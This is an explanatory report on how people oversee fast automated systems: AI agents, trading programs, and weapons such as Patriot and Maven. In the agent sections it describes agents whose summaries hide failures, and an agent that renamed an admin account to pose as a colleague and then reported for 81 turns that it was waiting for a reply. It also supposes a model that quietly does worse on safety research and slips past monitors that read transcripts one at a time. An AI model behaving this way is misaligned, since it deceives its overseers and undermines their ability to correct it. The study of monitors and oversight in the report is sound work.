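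By this argument, the user of an AI agent has to supervise it while trying to get a job done. To judge a request properly, the user must understand the task, remember what the agent has done so far and foresee what the next action will change. The agent's reasoning, commands and messages arrive faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to approve requests out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the user's skills fade because they no longer do the underlying work. When something goes wrong, the user has to take over a job they have not been following and are out of practice at doing.

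The paper adds that companies use people's responses to train later models. If tired users approve poor work, their approvals may teach the next model that such work is acceptable, and that model will then need better supervision from people who have become worse at supervising. This is plausible, but the size of the effect would depend on how much a company relies on ordinary users' approvals in training and how well it filters them.

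Supervisors can lose track of an agent's work or lose the skill to do that work themselves, and the two problems need different remedies. A programmer who returns to an agent's work after lunch may catch up in half an hour by reading the changes, and clearer displays and well-timed pauses can help. But a programmer who has written no code for two years may read the same changes and fail to see what is wrong with them, and needs practice.

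The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite several reports of users who stopped looking closely at what they approved. Fortin describes interviews in which developers complained of fatigue, which the IBM researchers who interviewed them attributed partly to constant permission requests. People also lose track of the work. In research that the position paper reviews, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became so unfamiliar with the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. Both assumptions are sensible shortcuts when time is short, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

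The evidence on long-term loss of skill is more mixed. Some of the studies in the position paper found weaker critical thinking or less vigilance among people who relied on AI. One preliminary study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show that a programmer can no longer spot a dangerous command. Experts also relied too much on AI when they worked slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. This isn't evidence of skill loss, because the person had never acquired the skill in question.

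*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a company study that surveyed 132 of Anthropic's engineers and found concern about fading skills alongside higher productivity. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the same research, records that human contributions per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, while the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Engineers were getting less practice, but neither the survey nor these counts measured whether they had become worse at finding faults.

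By contrast, the comparison of deletion rates at Anthropic found no sign that agent-written code was worse. The English breast-screening study also found that experts' ability to detect cancer held up over long runs of cases, although it followed them over hours of work, not years of relying on a machine. Supervisors may also need different skills from the people who once did the work by hand. A manager can judge whether a change serves the customer without being able to write it, and good tests can catch many faults that an out-of-practice programmer would miss. This argument is weakest for actions that nobody can test beforehand, such as a permanent change to a live database, because the supervisor has to recognise the danger from the command alone.

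None of this research measures how many of an agent's errors the same people catch before and after months of relying on it. A company could do this by planting errors in its engineers' work at the start and end of a year, while a comparison group kept doing part of the work by hand. If both groups caught the same share, the fear of skill loss would look exaggerated, at least over a year. If the group that relied on agents caught a smaller share, the company would also learn roughly how much practice prevents the decline.

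A company can lose skill even if none of its employees do. At Anthropic, junior staff made up 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026, and their share of the technical workforce fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Hochstein points out that senior engineers begin as junior ones. A company with plenty of experienced reviewers may not notice the effects of failing to train their successors for years, perhaps a decade. By then, it cannot quickly hire replacements if the rest of the industry has also failed to train them.

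Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build pauses into agents at important points and design displays that help people understand the work again. They also want employers to teach staff the signs of fatigue and set aside time for them to practise the skills that oversight requires. These measures use up some of the time agents save, which gives a busy company a reason to postpone them.

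### Can AI help overseers keep up?

A summary is the simplest aid. If a program cut Claude's weekly output for an engineer to a fiftieth of its length, reading it would take about eight and a half hours instead of 424. But the engineer would then be checking the summary rather than the output itself, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that hide failures.

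*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a case in which such a summary would have concealed the problem. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking for Turner's account, it renamed the administrator account it was using "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read a digest of those reports would have thought the colleague was slow to answer. A separate program that summarised the log of actions would have been much more likely to reveal the mistake, because the log included the renaming.

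Automated monitors go further by looking for problems themselves. The same paper examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

There was usually time to act. The typical fault entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and the typical gap before its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. If the steps took equal time, that gap would last half an hour in a 45-minute run. A person who watches only for symptoms would miss the fault during that time, while a monitor that compares the agent's beliefs with the evidence might not. The researchers judged that independent AI reviewers could have detected most of the faults, but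 they based this largely on a language model's annotations of what a reviewer would have been able to see, not on a trial of working monitors. The main results cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often such a monitor would raise a false alarm over a sound run.

False alarms matter because people have to review them. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that flags nine of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones will send people about 109 cases, about one in 12 of them real. If reviewers recognise three-fifths of the harmful actions they see, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, they will stop five or six of the original ten. A monitor that flagged 99 per cent of harmful actions would raise that only to about six, whereas reviewers who recognised 90 per cent of the harmful actions they saw would raise it to about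 eight. A company that already has a good monitor may therefore gain more by giving reviewers clearer information and more time.

Large organisations may not have enough reviewers to read every transcript their monitors flag. According to figures from Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts its monitors flag. At that ratio, a person almost never sees a flagged case unless another program has ranked it near the top. The ranking program then does much of the oversight, so people also need to read some transcripts it ranked near the bottom to check how well it ranks them.

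Monitors can catch a forbidden command more easily than deliberately poor work, because the command leaves a clear trace and the poor work can look like an honest attempt that failed. Suppose a model did slightly worse work whenever a task was described as safety research. A monitor that examined transcripts one at a time would probably miss the pattern. Researchers could look for it by giving the model matched tasks, some described as safety research and some not, and comparing the results.

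Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Interpretability researchers study this activity to work out how a model reaches its outputs. A monitor that used it could be a useful addition even if it made mistakes, because it might fail in different cases from one that reads only the transcript.

Outsiders have little way to judge how well a company's people and monitors work together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish a measure of how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. The share of planted harmful actions that a company stopped before they became irreversible would be more informative than the number of flagged transcripts, which rises with every false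 alarm.

AI may also help groups decide what limits to set. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and the system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The participants ranked and criticised the drafts, and the system revised them. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

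In overseeing agents, such a system could save a committee time in finding wording that its members accept. The members would still need to form opinions, read the drafts and comment on them, so it could not help with a request that expires in ten minutes. It would be more useful for the slower task of revising standing instructions, where a company's lawyers, engineers and customers may disagree about what an agent should be free to do. Instructions that everyone accepts could still be flawed. The British groups discussed public questions on which every participant could hold a view, but a group that sets limits for an agent also has to understand what the agent can do. If the same model drafts the limits and later works under them, the group should also have someone else check the draft for gaps.

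## What have financial markets learned about stopping fast systems?

Exchanges and brokers have long set limits on trading programs that nobody can supervise one action at a time. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and few people would call them AI, so their record is better evidence about speed than about learning systems. The record is detailed because exchanges time trades to the millisecond or better and regulators can make a firm explain what went wrong.

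### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the broker's 2012 failure back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

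In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this on to the router.

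Knight made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. The SEC found that Knight completed 4 million trades, but *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives 4 million as the number of orders sent. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost an average of about $10 million on these positions for each minute of the malfunction.

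As the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account for trades the firm could not match to a customer's order. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight servers, and further customer orders triggered it on those seven as well.

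Several ordinary controls would have prevented the loss or cut it short.

| Control | When it would have worked | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Retest old code after changing it | 2005 | No written rule |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Late July 2012 | No written rule |
| Treat the router's error emails as alerts | From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened | 97 emails that nobody acted on |
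| Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Soon after the market opened | No such check |
| Block new orders when an account passes its limit | Soon after the market opened | A $2 million limit with no link to the router |
| Tell staff when to disconnect a faulty system | Once staff saw the positions | No procedure |

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. A limit that tight might have blocked legitimate business, but with the missing link in place, even one a hundred times higher would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost roughly $14 million by then.

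Knight already knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

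### What stopped the flash crash of 2010?

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, though no single program malfunctioned as Knight's did. The SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, published a joint report that September, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. According to the summary, worries about Greek debt had already been driving prices down, and standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

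At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

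Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon tried to sell the contracts, mostly to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. All these trades counted as volume. If trading rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute because fast traders were selling to one another, the fund's program would raise its sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

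By 2:45:28 the offers to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, this kind of pause begins when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant six index points, or about half a per cent. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new starting price. Few people could have understood the situation in five seconds, but the pause let buy orders build up without sell orders using up each one. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

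Trading in individual stocks, which happens elsewhere, was still disrupted. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms switched to manual trading and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. Orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, with shares selling for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000.

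Researchers still disagree about what set off the crash. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by "spoofing", which means misleading others about supply and demand with large orders that the trader intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. His main spoofing program accounted for 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market.

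Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They reconstructed the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price, where his orders stood, had little or no relation to later prices. Sarao also cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall, which makes them less likely to have been the immediate trigger. Aldrich and colleagues agree with the official account, which blames a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market, but say they can't rule out that some programs reacted to his orders.

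Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini account to test whether the fast traders were to blame. They found that these traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. The fast traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had kept buying.

A third explanation is that the links between markets failed. Some traders buy a stock where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices on different exchanges in line and lets a seller on one exchange reach buyers on another. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen reports that this trading broke down before prices fell, and that the stocks where it broke down first were also the first to crash. He and Albert Menkveld estimate that the mutual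 fund group lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into a market that was cut off from buyers elsewhere. This explanation is compatible with the official one, since a large sale pushes prices down further when it reaches fewer buyers.

People usually credit the five-second pause with the recovery, but with only one such crash to study, nobody can say how much of the recovery it produced. According to the trade body FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices in the E-mini quickly returned to normal after the pause. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. At about the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. The recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now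 tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause may have helped the data to catch up.

### Price jumps that end before anyone can react

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for events too brief for people to follow. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day.

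The longer events fitted a power law, a pattern common in market data in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below such times the market enters an all-machine phase, in which only programs influence the price.

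They explain the change with a model in which N traders choose strategies that respond to the last m price moves, each recorded as up or down. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of N. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders act alike, and the swings grow in proportion to N. Four times as many traders would then produce swings about four times as large, instead of twice as large. The fastest programs can't process a long history in time, so m is small. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 per strategy.

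This shows that crowding could produce sudden jumps, but the price data did not identify who was trading. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined jumps mostly from the financial crisis years of 2007 and 2008 and found a simpler cause for many of them. In at least 60 per cent of the events, a single order to trade immediately at any available price accounted for the largest part of the move. Fewer than 40 per cent of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

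*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended that work to 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years, counting 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events came from one airline's shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain companies were rushing to buy back their shares. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and the largest price jumps followed small amounts of trading. Both patterns suggest a shortage of liquidity, meaning standing orders that others can trade against. When traders cancel those orders, even a modest purchase or sale has to be filled far from the current price.

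On this account, it hardly matters whether a person or a program sends the order that starts the jump. Henrichs and colleagues weaken the case that a new kind of machine behaviour is needed to explain the statistics from Johnson and colleagues, though they did not refute those statistics, because they used different stocks and years. People can't step in during an event that lasts less than 1.5 seconds, whatever starts it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders whose strategies run against the popular ones. If thin liquidity is the main problem, exchanges would do more good by limiting how far a single order can move the price. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) supports such limits, because it attributes the crashes to orders that sweep through one exchange's prices and to US rules that protect only the best price on each exchange.

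### How the brakes work

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that appear to be errors or duplicates, or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The check works at machine speed and can stop the first bad trade, but it has to be in the right place. Knight checked orders before they entered its router and had too few checks on the orders leaving it.

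A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or the firm can set it to trigger automatically when losses reach a certain level. It can't undo completed trades, and a firm that disconnects partway through a series of trades may be left holding shares it had planned to sell a moment later. This gives staff a reason to hesitate, so a written rule about when to disconnect is more valuable.

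Price bands limit how far a price can move in a short time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first US version, introduced that June, which halted trading in a stock for five minutes on every exchange if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. It could act only after someone had traded at the extreme price. The bands that replaced it from 2013 prevent such trades. For most large companies' shares, trades must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A jump of 1 per cent in half a second usually stays inside the band, so the bands don't prevent most of the events that Johnson and colleagues counted.

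Market-wide halts depend on an index instead of a single stock. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. If it falls 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its worst, so the flash crash did not trigger a market-wide halt.

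Some exchanges also slow all orders down all the time. In 2016 the US exchange IEX began sending orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update its prices before a faster trader can exploit an old one. The delay is far too short for a person to react, since the grandmaster in Johnson's comparison would need almost 2,000 times as long. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the market as a whole. In one half-second of trading, price reports that arrived late in batches were followed within milliseconds by sudden price changes elsewhere, apparently because programs treated each batch as a burst of new activity. A delay that makes one exchange fairer could therefore cause programs on other exchanges to react wrongly.

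The length of a pause determines who can use it. A five-second pause in the E-mini market gave buy orders time to gather, while a 15-minute pause gives people time to read the news, call a colleague and change their minds.

### How well have the brakes worked?

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 US stocks and funds, most of them soon after the market opened. The bands prevented a repeat of the penny trades of 2010. But the pauses also made funds harder to value, because several of the stocks they held had stopped trading. Some funds fell by a third or more while the shares they owned fell much less. The S&P 500 was down about 5 per cent at its lowest, too little to trigger the market-wide halt. US exchanges later changed their rules for reopening paused stocks.

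The market-wide halt had its main test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall never reached the 13 per cent threshold. On three of the four days the index closed more than 7 per cent down. The halts did not reverse the falls, and should not have, because investors were responding to real news about a disease and its economic damage. A halt can help the market absorb such news in an orderly way. In 2010 no such news had arrived to justify the sudden fall, and a brief interruption gave prices a chance to return to where they had been.

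China's version began on 4 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. The exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5 per cent, and closed for the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of the opening, and that half hour included the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

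The design made this outcome more likely. Chinese share prices had swung violently the previous summer, so a 5 per cent move was far less unusual than a 7 per cent fall in the United States. The second limit was also only two percentage points beyond the first, so investors who returned from the pause knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

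Investors who fear being unable to sell during a trading halt may trigger the halt by selling early. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares during the afternoon, and the index is down 4.5 per cent when trading halts at 5 per cent. Selling now avoids the risk of being unable to sell later, but it also pushes the index closer to the limit and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell early. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this mechanism in a 1994 theoretical model.

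China's circuit breaker probably sped up the selling on the two worst days of January 2016, when the index reached its second limit within minutes of each reopening, but it did not create the reasons to sell. Prices near a limit are usually there because something is driving them down, and they may keep falling with or without a rush to sell. Investors that month were worried about the Chinese currency and about the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares kept falling after the regulator removed the halts, and the main Shanghai index lost more than a fifth of its value in January.

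Studies of limits on individual stocks, which provide many more cases, have produced mixed results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay reported in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of this at the lower limit. If the cause were fear of being unable to sell, the effect should have been stronger at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain in 2007. When a Spanish stock reached its limit, the exchange held an auction lasting a few minutes and then let trading continue, so investors lost little by waiting. In Taiwan, the limit stayed in place until the end of the day.

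The American halts of March 2020 provide less evidence on this than their number suggests. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index fell 7 per cent within minutes of the market opening. Investors had made up their minds overnight and had little time to react to an approaching limit. Only the 18 March halt came in the middle of the day. None of these days brought a second halt, but the next threshold was six percentage points further down, three times the distance in China. Overall, the evidence fits a magnet effect that grows with the length of the closure and with how near it seems, and an exchange can weaken it by keeping pauses short and thresholds well apart.

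### Why could markets have brakes at all?

A traded share has a public price, so an exchange can set a limit at 5 per cent without knowing why the price is moving. Few of an AI agent's actions can be measured so simply, and even in markets some errors don't show up in the price. Knight traded in 154 stocks. In 37 of them, the price moved more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half the volume. In many of the others, the price moved too little for a rule based only on price to be much use. The single-stock halts then in force also did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when Knight's losses were already growing. Knight's own records of what it had bought and sold were a much better measure of the fault.

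A brake also has to cover every place where the activity can continue. All E-mini trading is on one exchange, so one pause stopped all of it, but US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges and in private venues. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. The regulators' first reform made single-stock halts apply everywhere at once.

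The exchanges could also repair some of the damage afterwards. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. Buyers and sellers did not then exchange shares and money until three days after a trade, so the exchanges had hours to reverse mistakes that programs had made in seconds. But the 60 per cent line was arbitrary, and someone who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Knight got even less relief because most of its trades had taken place at believable prices. The exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to pay for the rest.

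## What happens when weapons leave only seconds or minutes to decide?

US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash of 2010, but nobody can undo a missile strike. An operator can sometimes abort a missile in flight, which adds a few seconds in which the decision can be reversed. Circuit breakers are also hard to copy in war because no shared authority can halt both sides at once, as an exchange can with its traders. A commander who pauses alone may give the enemy time to shoot first.

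### Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft?

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by their flight paths and by whether they answer a coded radio signal called IFF (identification friend or foe). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

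Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, helped study Patriot before it entered service in 1984. That work suggested that Patriot's automatic mode, whose logic came from a system built for nuclear war, handled ambiguous cases poorly. The Army at first advised against using it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army came away convinced that it worked.

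On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

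The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area. US Central Command concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

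Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before Patriot could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley writes that the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The new safeguard worked only if the officer remembered, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

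Central Command gave a different account of the order in its summary, stating that headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries had reported the same track, which made everyone "increasingly confident" that it was real. But a second Patriot battery's report is weak confirmation if both batteries can make the same mistake. Hawley records that an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

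Patriot performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. US Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 missions, but those shootdowns were two of the 11 occasions on which the units fired, or 18 per cent. When real threats are so rare, a large share of a system's alarms can be false even if it almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

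The crews had little reason to suspect this. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had exposed the classification errors, but developers had not fully fixed them and operator training did not cover them. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to investigate, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews practised set routines and learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

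The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they had information to add to the computer's classification. The person who decided to fire on the Tornado, killing its crew, had little information except that classification. A display of friendly flights could have helped that person make much better use of the same minute.

### What can one officer's judgement show?

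Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Oko then reported four more missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

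Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that didn't depend on Oko. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also had more time than the Patriot crew, because a missile from the United States would take around half an hour to arrive. The Patriot crew feared their post would be destroyed within the minute if they were wrong, a danger Petrov did not necessarily face.

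The case shows that a person can reject a warning that a simple automatic rule would have passed on, but not how often people would do so. Even if only one officer in ten would have made Petrov's decision, there would still have been a one-in-ten chance of the same outcome. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, so another officer on duty might have reported an attack. We also don't know whether such a report would have started a war, because people above him would have decided whether to retaliate. The same scepticism could have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

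People under pressure can also misread a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines that case alongside the Patriot incidents and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Petrov's story is a better-known example of human judgement than any of these, but it is one success among several failures, and nobody has a full count of the successes or the failures.

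### What do we know about Maven and the Minab school strike?

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, combines intelligence from many sources. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used it in the 2026 war on Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

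On the first day, 28 February, a US strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that the US military, relying on outdated intelligence, believed it was hitting a nearby Revolutionary Guards naval base. It also warns that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it.

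Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and International Business Times UK, in *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), relay these findings, but their headlines mention only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, but he was not speaking for the inquiry. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

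Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry, which began in March and included interviews with service members. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers were pressing the Pentagon that month to release the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By 26 November it had still not done so.

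These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, and an old record could have misled a human analyst just as easily. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. To judge how much AI contributed to the error, outsiders would need to know whether Maven showed reviewers the age of its information and how long the reviewers had to check it.

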